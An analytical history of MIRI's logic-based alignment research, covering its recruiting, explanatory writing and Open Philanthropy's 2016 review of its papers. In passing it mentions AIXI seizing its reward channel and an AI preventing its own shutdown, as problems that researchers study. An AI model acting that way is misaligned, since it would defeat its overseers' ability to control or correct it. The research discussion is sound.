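Studying a reasoner that is unsure what various programs will do requires a way to write claims about programs. Logic already had one, along with a large body of theory for handling such claims. Putting probabilities on logical sentences seemed to Soares the simplest way to study a reasoner that cannot work out everything that follows from what it knows, though he said MIRI would happily switch to better tools when they appeared. Yudkowsky had given a similar reason in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*: first-order logic, the standard formal language of "for all" and "there exists", came with ready-made machinery for self-reference, although it suited few environments outside a computer chip.

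A formal model can also be useful when it is wrong, because people can say exactly what is wrong with it. In the discussion below that post, Yudkowsky pointed to AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent, which predicts its environment using Solomonoff's method and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Nobody can run AIXI, but Yudkowsky said that having the definition let him state exactly what he disliked about it, for example that the agent would seize control of the channel that delivers its rewards. He wanted readers to treat tiling agents the same way, and said that a list of five key properties that tiling agents lack would be significant progress.

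MIRI chose its problems by asking what people would still be unable to solve if the challenge were far simpler. On MIRI's blog in 2015, Soares explained the method by imagining a computer the size of Jupiter. Such a computer could answer questions about pictures by running through every program up to some length, keeping those that had correctly predicted its past scores, and giving whatever answers they predicted would score best. But nobody knew how to program it to fill the universe with diamond, because it would have to find the carbon atoms in its own model of the world. MIRI took such failures as a sign that theory was missing.

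MIRI selected only problems that people could not safely leave to a machine, that ordinary AI research would probably not address, and that mathematicians could make progress on immediately. The last condition alone may explain much of MIRI's focus on logic, since a problem that nobody could yet state formally would not meet it.

MIRI also hoped that neglected problems would be easy. In the 2013 post *The Inefficiency of Theoretical Discovery*, Muehlhauser guessed that theoretical progress comes quickly where it has no profitable use, where few able people have tried, where new tools have arrived, or where only people with unusual views would value it. Soares later described MIRI's most interesting finds as "low-hanging fruit on strange branches". Löb's theorem, for instance, is an odd tool for game theory, but it showed that programs with different code can cooperate safely.

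A machine-learning researcher objected in the comments below Muehlhauser's post. In their experience, someone else had already explored almost every promising idea. They argued that new results came easily to MIRI because it had invented the decision theory of FairBot and its relatives, and nobody else studied it. The commenter had done much the same in high school, making up mathematical objects for fun and proving things about them. Christiano, who co-wrote the FairBot paper, agreed that this was a toy problem on which one should expect fast progress. He thought that with a nice theorem at the end it would make a fairly normal paper in theoretical computer science, "except for the unfashionable use of mathematical logic".

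This disagreement is hard to settle from the results alone, because theorems can come quickly whether other researchers overlooked a problem or had good reason not to work on it.

Soares wrote that one MIRI project, Fallenstein and Kumar's work on self-trust in the HOL4 proof assistant, was partly meant to nudge program verification researchers towards tools that can handle systems that change themselves. The follow-on project, which Kumar led, went slowly because HOL itself needed more development first.

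### Yudkowsky's suspicion of hard proofs

Before Open Philanthropy's 2016 review, Yudkowsky described his view of the research in an email that Soares later published with comments. Yudkowsky wrote that progress in AI safety mostly looks like conceptual clarity. In his example, people start by joking that an AI with an off switch might be dangerous to whoever is holding the switch, and somebody makes progress by turning the joke into a definite problem.

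Stuart Armstrong had done this with "utility indifference", a proposal for adjusting a system's goals so that it has no reason either to cause or to prevent its own shutdown. Yudkowsky and Fallenstein noticed that Armstrong's original version failed completely. Yudkowsky still counted it as a lot of progress, because anyone who had seen it fail would know that there was a problem to solve. He thought much of the benefit to the world came from getting more people to that stage, which does not take complicated mathematics. He expected simple ideas of this kind to decide the battle for "the hearts of future grad students".

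He regarded hard proofs as a bad sign. If MIRI's current solution to a problem looked hard, he thought, that was "a place where we're flailing around", grasping at complicated results to understand a confusing subject slightly better. He expected that the core of a technique that could go into a safe AI would probably take only three paragraphs to explain, and that a reviewer who had not spent years struggling with the problem would think, "Oh I could have thought of that." He compared such techniques to Judea Pearl's causal models, whose basic concept is simple although Pearl proved many difficult things about it.

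If Yudkowsky was right, mathematical opacity should have been a temporary problem, and anyone who could read three paragraphs would eventually be able to understand the best work. But that work would not have been much easier to judge. Academic reviewers often treat a difficult proof as a sign of quality, and on his account they should not. He thought that when a result looked obvious to outsiders, only people who had worked on the problem for years could tell whether it was a real advance.

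Logical induction, which MIRI announced a few months later, partly fits his description. The criterion takes a paragraph to state, and most of the paper's 130 pages prove properties of it.

### Could problems in logic attract people?

The tiling agents post appeared on LessWrong, the discussion site Yudkowsky founded. LessWrong's index page on the subject, *Tiling Agents*, lists 259 comments on the post. Many were arguments about whether MIRI should be doing this kind of work at all.

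Jonah Sinick, one of the most persistent critics, agreed that nobody could assume a self-modifying AI would keep its goals. But he saw no reason to prefer this model of such an AI to countless others, such as the Chinese economy or a chess program that adjusts how it evaluates positions. He thought MIRI would reduce the risk more efficiently by teaching people to reason better and bringing together people who cared about the world's welfare.

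He also doubted that problems in mathematical logic were a good way to get people working on Friendly AI, because logic seemed to him far removed from what such an AI would need. He argued that people who cared about AI safety would not forget about it if they had no problem to work on, and that others would take it up unprompted as advanced AI came closer.

Someone who worked at MIRI replied that brilliant people had come to say the subject had opened their eyes and to ask where to start. Until then, MIRI could only answer that it had not written down a technical agenda, and they had gone back to machine learning or finance. One commenter recognised themselves in this description, having chosen two years earlier to finish a doctorate instead. Another had met many people who were unimpressed with MIRI, partly because it seemed to do nothing but idle philosophy. A third said that a year earlier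 MIRI had seemed to be stalling and spending its money on Harry Potter fan fiction, but that its technical research had now made a good impression.

Others thought that Sinick had drawn a false distinction. They argued that a self-improving system needs a theory of correct reasoning and that logic is the theory we have, so problems in logic are themselves Friendly AI problems. Sinick answered that people reason without mathematical logic.

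The replies suggest that having definite problems to work on improved MIRI's standing with some readers and might have kept a few recruits, but they do not show that the problems had to be in logic. The commenters were also not typical, since they were reading about a draft that Yudkowsky had aimed at mathematicians and "the highly mathematically literate".

### Workshops, reading lists and hires

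MIRI found researchers mainly through workshops. In November 2012 four people met for a week and produced the core result of a paper on probabilistic logic, which encouraged MIRI to try the format on a larger scale. The five workshops of 2013 had between 8 and 13 participants each. When MIRI asked first-time participants how happy they were to have come, the median answer was 8.5 out of 10.

According to MIRI's review of that year, 15 of the 35 participants had a doctorate, nine of them in mathematics and four in computer science. Only three held a university post of assistant professor or higher. Almost all were under 30 and had few publications. Muehlhauser wanted more experienced people, who would know related results and how to write papers for peer review.

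MIRI opened applications to its workshops in June 2013 and had received 227 by the end of the year, not counting spam and people who were clearly incapable of mathematical research. It had processed 180 of them and judged 60 promising, and 23 of those 60 had attended a workshop. About half of the 23 had previously had little or no contact with MIRI. So MIRI, which had only just turned to technical work, could find dozens of people with enough mathematics to interest it.

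MIRI also published a list of recommended courses for would-be researchers. About a dozen people wrote in about it during 2013, but the page had more visitors than MIRI's donation page, and some supporters said they routinely sent clever young acquaintances to it. The list helped at least one person, Soares, enter the field. The mathematics had been a barrier for him, but after a few months of working through several of the textbooks he was able to attend a workshop that year. In December he posted *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* for other readers. MIRI hired him in 2014, and he became its director in 2015.

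Few hires followed from this. MIRI's *Research Updates* (2014) announced four new researchers. Two of them, Soares and Fallenstein, would work on Friendly AI, and both had attended workshops in 2013. The next big effort came in the summer of 2015, when MIRI ran six workshops and a three-week fellows programme for mathematicians and computer scientists. *An Astounding Year* (2015) gave the aim as loosening a "talent bottleneck".

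According to MIRI's *2015 in review* (2016), these events led directly to job offers for Mihály Bárász and Scott Garrabrant. MIRI hired four research fellows in 2015: LaVictoire, Jessica Taylor, Andrew Critch and Garrabrant. The core team grew only from three to six, because Soares had moved out of research to run the institute. In 2016 MIRI slowed its hiring to settle the newcomers in and write up a backlog of results. It also assigned half of its researchers to the new machine-learning agenda that year.

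A wider circle formed around these few people. In 2015 MIRI began to pay its research associates, most of whom were based elsewhere, and named seven who had made significant contributions. It sponsored 36 meetings of local groups called MIRIx. MIRI researchers and their collaborators wrote 139 posts on a new public forum for agent foundations. The local groups also did some research. MIRI (2016) reported that a member of the Los Angeles group presented a paper on logical uncertainty at a 2016 conference. Its seven authors included Garrabrant and Abram Demski, who both joined MIRI's staff.

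More established researchers came to some events too. In 2016 MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) held a series of talks and workshops that drew over fifty people from twenty-five institutions, according to FHI's *Annual Review 2016*. But those talks covered AI safety in general, so the turnout is weak evidence of interest in logic.

People outside this circle did much less. Muehlhauser reported that the 2013 workshops had introduced many new people to the problems but had led to less independent work than he had hoped. He still thought researchers could treat many of the problems as ordinary questions in logic, computer science or economics, and he had found earlier related work on every one that Yudkowsky had described. In practice, though, the people who contributed most kept Friendly AI in mind. Others could "work all day on stuff that's very close to what we care about"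 and produce nothing useful for it.

This counts against one of MIRI's original reasons for choosing mathematics, that a mathematician could help without caring about AI risk. It also suggests that something was scarcer than mathematical ability. Nine people with mathematics doctorates attended MIRI's workshops in 2013, and MIRI hired two participants. The records don't include its reasons for passing over the rest, or how many of them would have wanted a job.

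### Explaining the work to more people

Writing explanations took time that MIRI wanted for research. The tiling agents draft took researchers about two months. For a later problem, about reasoners that are part of the world they model, MIRI tried an approach that took less time. Yudkowsky wrote down his thoughts for a Facebook group, and Robby Bensinger worked with others to turn them into clearer posts. Muehlhauser hoped to hire more writers.

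LaVictoire's *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research* began as a talk at a MIRIx workshop, which he expanded into a primer for new researchers. When he posted it on LessWrong, a self-described layman said he could not follow one of the first steps. The primer seemed to him to jump straight into logic, and he asked why facts about formal systems should apply to AI systems at all. LaVictoire replied that MIRI studied these cases because they were easier to prove theorems about, and hoped that many of the findings would still hold once researchers added randomness and limited computing power. The reader found this the most direct answer he had seen, and LaVictoire said he would try to work it into the introduction.

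"Embedded Agency" (2018), by Demski and Garrabrant, put the reasons for the research first, in hand-drawn panels with handwritten text and very little formal notation. One character, Alexei, plays a video game from outside it, and the boundary between him and the game is clear. Another, Emmy, lives inside the world she is trying to understand and is made of the same stuff as everything else in it. Demski and Garrabrant used the contrast to show why decision theory, world models and trust in successors are all hard for an agent in Emmy's position. When Rice and Manheim surveyed the arguments for highly reliable agent design in 2022, they cited "Embedded Agency" as the most recent and comprehensive description of parts of the approach. So it became a standard reference, at least among people already writing about the subject.

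Other people wrote their own explanations. *Strange Loops* starts from Douglas Hofstadter's popular book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* and works through Gödel's and Löb's theorems to "Embedded Agency". One reader thanked the author and wished there were many more good explanations of MIRI-like research, then added that perhaps not much could be improved. Another still had basic questions and took this as a sign of not seeing the larger picture.

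Infra-Bayesianism also needed explaining. Vanessa Kosoy, one of the 2015 research associates, developed the theory with Alexander Appel starting in 2020. An ordinary Bayesian reasoner needs hypotheses that describe its whole environment, and it can't have them if the environment is more complicated than the reasoner. An infra-Bayesian reasoner can use hypotheses that describe only part of the environment. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the reasoner judges a plan by its worst expected result across the set.

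The idea behind infra-Bayesianism can be stated briefly, but the posts that introduced it used a good deal of measure theory and functional analysis. In 2022 Jan Kirchner wrote *Elementary Infra-Bayesianism* and Thomas Larsen wrote *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation*, both for readers who could not get through the original posts.

There is little evidence that any of these explanations brought in many new people. Nobody seems to have counted how many readers of LaVictoire's primer or "Embedded Agency" went on to do research, and comments come only from people interested enough to leave one. The clearest success is still Soares, who entered the field by reading textbooks. Other signs of interest, such as Levine's 2026 introduction to the field for fellow mathematicians, do not show which explanation, if any, was responsible.

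### Where the results appeared

In its review of 2015, MIRI listed sixteen pieces of work on logical uncertainty, world models, decision theory and trust in successors. Six had appeared or were about to appear in conference proceedings, six were preprints or technical reports, and four were formally unpublished. Three of the six conference papers went to the annual conference on artificial general intelligence, whose attendees already took the subject seriously.

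Before the 2016 review, Soares predicted that most outside academics would respond much as reviewers for IJCAI, a leading AI conference, had responded to MIRI's work. He expected them to find the paper fairly well written and the mathematics correct, but to be unsure whether the mathematics was hard, what problem it was meant to solve or what use it had.

Soares also said that one reason for a nonprofit to work on these problems was that they were often "an awkward fit for academia". But several of the main results did reach academic outlets, sometimes years later.

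| Result | Academic outlet | People outside MIRI who worked on it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-trust in a proof assistant | Interactive Theorem Proving, 2015 | Ramana Kumar |
| Reflective oracles | Logic, Rationality and Interaction, 2015; Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, 2016 | Jan Leike |
| Logical induction | Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge, 2017 | Caspar Oesterheld, Vincent Conitzer |
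| Cooperation between programs with limited budgets | *Journal of Symbolic Logic*, 2019 | Michael Dennis, Stuart Russell; Duclaux and colleagues |
| Functional decision theory | *Journal of Philosophy*, 2020 | Benjamin Levinstein |

Reflective oracles illustrate what helped others take up the work. Game theorists had long known that two players in a repeated game will learn to predict each other if each begins by giving some probability, a "grain of truth", to the strategy the other is using. But if each player considers every strategy in some large class, working out the best reply usually takes more computing power than any strategy in the class has. The players' own strategies then fall outside the class, so neither player can learn the other's.

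A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle itself. It answers at random where a definite answer would cause a paradox. Players with such an oracle can reason about one another and still belong to the class they are reasoning about. Leike, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, and MIRI's Taylor and Fallenstein used reflective oracles to solve the problem. Their paper was no less mathematical than the others MIRI had suggested for the 2016 review, but it answered a question that other people had already asked, and Soares thought outside reviewers would find it more impressive.

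Functional decision theory, the rule for making choices that MIRI favoured, also had a ready audience among philosophers, who had argued for decades about cases like the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of oneself. Levinstein and Soares (2020) could therefore present the theory in *Cheating Death in Damascus* as a new answer to an old debate. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) adapted logical induction's idea of a market that nobody can exploit. In their version, hypotheses bid against each other for the right to make decisions.

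Personal contact mattered as well. Every row of the table includes at least one paper that outsiders wrote with a current or former MIRI researcher. "Logical Induction" got unusual attention for a technical preprint when two well-known blogs, Scott Aaronson's *Shtetl-Optimized* and *The n-Category Café*, discussed it, but the mathematician who wrote the *n-Category Café* post had been an intern at MIRI. New theory often spreads through personal contact in any field, and joint papers with people like Russell and Conitzer show that well-established computer scientists could follow the work and thought it worth their time. However, only a small number did so, usually with somebody from MIRI to explain it.

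The Löbian obstacle has attracted less work, even though it has the shortest proof. In the discussion of *Seeking Collaborators*, a later call for help with research on tiling agents, one researcher in the area said they had "lost interest in the Löbian approach". They thought results about agents that reason with probabilities now looked strong enough, with "much less suspicious-looking solutions". If difficult mathematics had been the main thing keeping people away, the twelve-line theorem would probably have attracted more work than the 130-page paper.

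### Two studies of equations and readers

Two studies from 2012 asked how mathematics affects readers in general. Their results seem at first to conflict.

In *Heavy Use of Equations Impedes Communication Among Biologists*, Fawcett and Higginson (2012) counted the equations in 649 papers published in 1998 in three leading ecology and evolution journals, and compared the counts with later citations. Each additional equation per page of the main text was associated with 28% fewer citations. The drop came from nontheoretical papers, which cited the work 35% less for each additional equation per page. Theoretical papers tended to cite long, equation-heavy papers more. Equations in an appendix made no difference.

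In *The Nonsense Math Effect*, Eriksson (2012) showed 200 people with postgraduate degrees the abstracts of two published papers, one in evolutionary anthropology and one in sociology, and asked them to rate the quality of the research. He had added a sentence from an unrelated paper to one of the two abstracts, with an equation that made no sense there. People tended to rate the research more highly when its abstract included the equation. The effect did not appear among participants with degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine.

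The studies measured different things. Raters in Eriksson's experiment only had to form an impression of a short text and could admire an equation without understanding it, whereas a biologist has to understand a theory well enough to use it before citing it properly. So the same person could think highly of a mathematical paper and never build on it.

Both findings need care when applied to MIRI. Fawcett and Higginson could not show that equations caused papers to be cited less, since papers with many equations may also be about narrower subjects. They studied a field in which most researchers do experiments or fieldwork, whereas MIRI wrote many of its papers for logicians and theoretical computer scientists, the kind of readers equations did not put off. Their result is more relevant to the many AI researchers who mostly run experiments. The finding about appendices mildly supports the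 approach of works like "Embedded Agency", which kept notation from interrupting the explanation.

Eriksson's result applies better to donors and general supporters than to academic reviewers. Some people without technical training may have thought better of MIRI because they could not follow its papers, so mathematical opacity could have helped its reputation in one group while reducing its readership in another. The LessWrong commenter who was impressed that MIRI was "finally publishing technical research" may have been responding to the quality of the work or only to its appearance, and one comment is not enough to tell which. Eriksson's equation was nonsense, whereas the proofs in MIRI's papers were mostly sound. Neither study had readers judge whether a correct theorem was worth proving.

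## The outside review of 2016

In 2016 Open Philanthropy ran something close to an experiment on who could judge MIRI's research. It was deciding how much money to give MIRI and had found the work "especially difficult to evaluate", as it explained when it announced the grant. So it sent several papers to academic specialists and to the AI researchers who advised it on risk. MIRI wrote down beforehand how it expected the reviewers to react.

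### How the review worked

MIRI sent Open Philanthropy five results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether further hires would make valuable contributions, so it had asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff. This also left out older papers that Christiano, one of the advisers, might have helped to write.

One result was Fallenstein and Kumar's paper on self-reference in the HOL4 proof assistant. The other four were about logical uncertainty:

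- In *Inductive Coherence* (2016), Garrabrant, Fallenstein, Demski and Soares defined a standard for assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences in a way that respects the logical relations between them.
- Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016), in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, studied how to predict the results of long computations after watching many shorter ones.
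- "Optimal Predictors" was a rough draft about what it means to approximate the answer to a yes-or-no question. Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, later gave a public version of the theory.
- Logical induction was still unpublished.

Open Philanthropy commissioned seven computer science professors and one graduate student as external reviewers. Its four technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, also reviewed the written papers, with two advisers per paper.

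| Result | External reviews | Internal reviews | Published reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reference paper | 1 | 2 | 1 external, 2 internal |
| *Inductive Coherence* | 2 | 2 | 2 external, 1 internal |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 2 | 2 | 2 external, 1 internal |
| "Optimal Predictors" | 2 | 2 | none |
| Logical induction | none | 2, by Christiano and Dewey | none |

There were eight reviewers, but the external reviews add up to seven, and Open Philanthropy did not explain the difference. All the published reviews are anonymous. One of the four advisers did not give permission to publish.

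Nick Beckstead, the programme officer in charge, asked the external reviewers and the advisers different questions. The reviewers were to assess whether the arguments were reasonable, whether the results were new, how hard they were to get, and whether they improved anyone's understanding of how to reason when there isn't time to work everything out. He left AI risk to the advisers, who had to say how far each result advanced MIRI's agenda and to what extent more work of the same kind would help to reduce the risk.

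Meanwhile Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda and had many conversations with MIRI staff. At the end, Dewey, Beckstead, the advisers and Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, met for a day to discuss their views.

### The paper that needed the rarest expertise

Of the five external reviews that Open Philanthropy published, the most favourable came from the self-reference paper's only external reviewer. That paper should have done worst if hard mathematics was what kept outsiders from appreciating MIRI's work.

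The reviewer called the paper "exceptionally well-written" and had no concerns about others' ability to build on it, although they would need a significant background in proof assistants. As far as the reviewer knew, nobody had previously built an arbitrarily tall tower of self-reasoning in a general-purpose proof assistant. The reviewer considered this an important milestone towards analysing systems that have some understanding of themselves.

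They also pointed out two omissions. Nobody had yet tried the method on a program that updates itself, though MIRI had already announced that Fallenstein and Kumar would next build toy models of agents in HOL, with a grant from the Future of Life Institute. Fallenstein and Kumar had also described a proof system inside HOL, but they did not seem to have written a working checker for its proofs there, which a self-updating program would need. The reviewer thought non-experts might easily overlook this second omission.

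This reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world could begin such a project immediately, because few people know the necessary logic and can also build software. Universities could train a few more each year, but they focus mostly on training people in more fashionable topics. Someone with the right background could probably finish the implementation in well under a year.

This number counts the people who could have done the work, which takes more expertise than judging it, so the number is easy to misread. Still, a funder that wants two reviewers and finds only one has a problem, because it cannot tell whether a second would have agreed.

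The two advisers who read the paper felt less able to judge its technique. One wrote, "I'm not really qualified to comment on technical merit of this work." The other said much the same, but thought it looked like the most impressive MIRI work they knew of. Both then gave clear opinions on whether it mattered for AI.

One reviewer, who had analysed the question in detail, doubted that principled AI systems would run into the Löbian obstacle. The reviewer expected such systems to reason with probabilities and to judge their own reliability by the kind of evidence people use to judge theirs. But the reviewer also thought that anyone who found the question clear-cut had probably not engaged seriously with MIRI's argument, and rated the paper about as promising as other AI safety research they had seen.

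The other adviser rated it less promising than usual. They expected AI systems to rely mainly on heuristics and to use logic only where it helped. They thought that even a system that did rely on proof would have easier ways around the problem, such as adding axioms for self-trust up to any finite depth.

Soares replied to the reviews point by point in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016). He explained that MIRI studied the obstacle because the best existing models of reasoning could not handle self-reference, and it hoped to learn from the failure what they lacked. It was not withholding a large but finite amount of self-trust from any actual agent. He also argued that if a method doesn't work, a heuristic that approximates it probably won't work very well either. The two sides disagreed about whether a real system would ever need the theorems, but neither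 questioned their correctness.

### Papers closer to mainstream computer science

The papers on logical uncertainty were closer to subjects that many academics study, and the published reviews of them were cooler.

A set of probabilities is *coherent* if it follows the rules of logic. For instance, if two claims cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true must be the sum of their separate probabilities. MIRI's notion of coherence comes from work that Haim Gaifman published in 1964, as Garrabrant and colleagues noted in "Logical Induction". No program can compute coherent probabilities for every sentence of arithmetic, so *Inductive Coherence* deals with guesses that approach coherent probabilities over time. It introduces the requirement that if a fast program can detect a pattern in what is provable, the guesses must reflect that pattern not much later.

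Both external reviewers understood the paper, and neither found a mistake in it. One of them worked on a related subject, making decisions with limited computing power, and had five objections:

- It was not clear why these were the right properties to want.
- The running time of the method was an exponential of an exponential.
- Someone who had to stop early and use the current guess would probably have no way of knowing how far it was from its final value.
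- For a sentence that arithmetic can neither prove nor disprove, the final value might not mean anything useful.
- There was no obvious way to include what a person already believed.

After a quick look at two or three other MIRI papers, this reviewer wrote that the researchers were "smart guys" but had "no real computer science sensibilities". The reviewer advised taking the remark with "a huge grain of salt" and was enthusiastic about the general area.

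The other reviewer thought the importance of the result was largely subjective. They were "not extremely impressed" but accepted that others might be. They wanted a natural example in which the new method gives sensible probabilities and older ones don't.

Soares agreed that this was a weakness and gave an example. Peano arithmetic has infinitely many axioms, and Solomonoff's method, applied in the obvious way, treats them as unrelated and so gives zero probability to all of them being true. A reasoner that starts from there cannot work out what is likely given that the axioms hold. The running time did not bother Soares, because MIRI had started from ideal methods that cannot be computed at all. He took "doubly exponential" to mean mainly "computable", which he considered progress.

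*Asymptotic Convergence* is a paper in online learning, a field in which a program makes one prediction after another, receives the answers, and is meant to do almost as well as the best of a given set of forecasters. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor let the answers arrive after longer and longer delays, as the results of longer and longer computations would.

An example in the paper shows that the usual way of scoring forecasters breaks down when the wait for answers keeps growing. Forecasters predict one fair coin toss once, a second toss ten times before learning how it landed, a third a hundred times, and so on. The best forecast is always 50%, but the newest toss always accounts for about nine tenths of all the predictions so far. Suppose one forecaster always gives heads a 100% chance. Under the paper's scoring rule, whenever the newest toss lands heads, that forecaster has at most 10%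 of the maximum penalty, against 25% for one who always says 50%. When it lands tails, the forecaster who predicted heads falls far behind, so the ranking keeps reversing forever. The paper's algorithm, EvOp, avoids this by comparing forecasters only on sequences of predictions in which each prediction came after the answer to the previous one.

Both external reviewers were specialists in the right field, and neither was impressed, but they disagreed about how new and how difficult the work was. One listed nine earlier papers and theses on delayed answers and pointed out that some existing results already covered delays without an upper limit. The other knew of no other paper that considered such delays. The first thought that an expert could reproduce the results in a couple of weeks and would need a month or two to write them up correctly, while the second thought a competent graduate student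 would need only a day or two.

The reviewers also misread, or at least read differently, the coin example. The reviewer who knew the literature asked why the paper ignored the simplest standard method, which averages the forecasters and gives less weight to those with larger past penalties. Soares replied that the example was meant to show that this method fails, because it ends up favoring whichever gambler has just been lucky. The other reviewer doubted that the sensible forecaster really does badly. That depends on the comparison, because the sensible forecaster cannot expect to lose to a rival chosen before the coins land, but the paper compares it with whichever rival turns out best afterwards.

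Both reviewers disliked the lack of concern for efficiency. One thought that assuming unlimited computing power was close to self-defeating, since the question arises only because computing power is limited.

Soares admitted that the notation was more unusual than it needed to be, since "we aren't natives to this subfield", but said that some of the differences were deliberate. MIRI was imagining a learner that watches all possible programs run, sees each one's result when it halts, and gradually learns to predict the predictable ones. He acknowledged that this was a "weird setup". Most of the standard simplifications would have changed the problem.

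#### A gap in a proof

The reviewer who knew the literature also found that the proof of the main theorem did not work as written. One step used a bound on the probability that a forecaster's luck reaches a certain amount. The bound is valid if that amount is fixed in advance, but the proof let it depend on the number of comparisons made so far, which is random. The reviewer illustrated the problem with an extreme case in which the amount is set equal to whatever the luck turns out to be. Luck then reaches it every time, although the bound puts the probability below 100%.

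The reviewer suspected that the proof could be repaired with considerable effort, and suggested starting by proving the bound separately for each fixed number of comparisons, then combining the results. The revised version of *Asymptotic Convergence* does this by adding up the probabilities for every possible number of comparisons. A footnote makes one definition more precise. Soares conceded that the proof had been "a bit lax", and Taylor clarified other steps that the reviewer had questioned.

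This was ordinary peer review. A well-matched specialist found a mistake in a proof, and MIRI had responded by September. Such a specialist was much easier to find than one for the self-reference paper.

### What Soares had predicted

Before the review, Beckstead asked Soares for the probability that external reviewers would find each paper "good", "bad" or "meh", or would say "I don't know what this is". Soares gave probabilities for the first three. The last column of the table classifies the reviews that followed.

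| Paper | Bad | Meh | Good | External reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reference paper | 25% | 65% | 10% | one good |
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | two meh |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 35% | 57% | 8% | two bad |
| "Optimal Predictors" | 40% | 35% | 25% | unpublished; "very mixed" |

The reviewers did not choose between these words, so classifying their reviews takes some judgement. The review of the self-reference paper is clearly good. Both reviewers of *Inductive Coherence* accepted the mathematics but saw little use for it, which roughly fits "meh", though the review with five objections could count as bad. The reviews of *Asymptotic Convergence* are bad, since one reviewer could not confirm the main result and the other thought the paper added very little to existing knowledge.

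On this reading, Soares had given a 10% chance to the reception that the self-reference paper got, 60% to each review of *Inductive Coherence*, and 35% to each review of *Asymptotic Convergence*. MIRI (2016) described the reviews as "generally negative" and mostly in line with these low-confidence predictions. The description of the general tone is fair. But if the reviews were independent, the forecasts implied a probability of about 0.44% for this exact set of five results, compared with about 0.41% if each of the three possible outcomes had been given an equal chance. If the harsher review of *Inductive Coherence* counts as bad, the forecasts did worse than equal chances would have.

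Soares expected most readers not to understand the self-reference paper, and a few to call its aim impossible "because something something Gödel", but the reviewer understood it thoroughly. He also said he would be quite surprised if reviewers found serious technical flaws, and thought they were most likely to imagine one in the self-reference paper. The real flaw was in *Asymptotic Convergence*. Five reviews are too few to measure anyone's skill at forecasting, but Soares seems to have overestimated how much trouble the most specialised mathematics would cause, at least for a reader whom Open Philanthropy had picked for the right background.

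"Optimal Predictors" would have been a better test of mathematical opacity. Soares thought its mathematics looked impressive, but that it was unfinished and its prose was worse. He expected most reviewers to "bounce off" it, and those who understood it to think it was onto something. The very mixed reviews fit this prediction, but without the reviews themselves, outsiders can't tell whether the unhappy reviewers were baffled or had understood the draft and disliked it.

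The review also left out the paper on reflective oracles, which Soares had included in his own top five and given at least a 40% chance of a good reception. He had room for it because he counted *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence* as a single result.

He agreed with the reviewers that neither of those two papers was very compelling on its own. One gave a way to respect logical relations between claims, and the other a way to learn from patterns, such as those in the digits of π. MIRI was surprised that the simplest methods for doing these two things appeared to be incompatible. An external reviewer assessing one of the papers had little reason to consider them together. But the adviser who reviewed *Inductive Coherence* had read a MIRI blog post describing the connection, and thought the conflict was perhaps more interesting than the paper itself, but was still not very optimistic.

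### How much unimpressed reviewers could show

According to Open Philanthropy, MIRI also predicted, more broadly, that reviewers would probably not be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress.

If MIRI was right, the reviews are very weak evidence about progress. Suppose a reviewer would be unimpressed 80% of the time if MIRI had made real progress, and 90% of the time if it hadn't. Someone who initially put the chance of real progress at 50% should lower it only to about 47% after reading an unimpressed review. But a group that had achieved nothing could have made the same prediction just as confidently, so the prediction shouldn't count in MIRI's favour.

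Beckstead had anticipated the problem when he asked for the forecasts. He said he would welcome being told that the exercise was a waste of time, along with a better way to find out whether MIRI had made progress. Soares did not propose one in the part of his answer that he later published. Open Philanthropy saw no compelling alternative beyond what it was already doing, such as talking at length with MIRI staff and other researchers concerned with AI safety.

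The reviews were more informative about narrower questions, such as whether a proof contained a mistake or a problem had already been studied, because a specialist can answer these without sharing MIRI's priorities. The prediction did not hold for the self-reference paper, whose reviewer seems to have been impressed without a long discussion.

Even after Dewey's 100 hours of discussion, far more than most reviewers could spend, Open Philanthropy was still unconvinced that the research was valuable. Dewey explained his doubts in an essay the following year. Of the advisers, Christiano had thought about these subjects the longest and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy suggested that this might be because he understood the problem better. But people who find a line of research promising also tend to spend more time on it, and Christiano had worked with MIRI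 before.

### Open Philanthropy's verdict

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress on its agenda and, more tentatively, that the agenda had little potential to reduce AI risk compared with other research Open Philanthropy might support. Reviewers of both kinds had found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", though the self-reference paper was a notable exception.

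The harshest line in the document is its summary of the advisers' view of the total output. They judged the reviewed work comparable to what "an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" might produce in one to three years, and thought a supervised student would have been substantially more productive. This was a damning comment on MIRI's productivity, because several researchers had written the papers. It can be discounted a little because it covered only the results under review, and Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection that favoured newer staff. At least two of the advisers had also said that they were not well placed to judge the technical quality of the paper that did best.

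The advisers generally did not believe solving MIRI's problems would be crucial for reducing the risk. Some thought solutions could be useful but would be hard to reach. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced AI capable of transforming society within 20 years. These judgments about relevance do not depend on whether the proofs were correct or difficult.

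Open Philanthropy still made a grant, a third of the annual sum it would have recommended if it had wanted MIRI to grow as fast as possible. Open Philanthropy (2017) later explained that it had not offered more in 2016 because it was unconvinced of the value of MIRI's approach and found the technical quality difficult to evaluate.

### The obstacles that the reviews document

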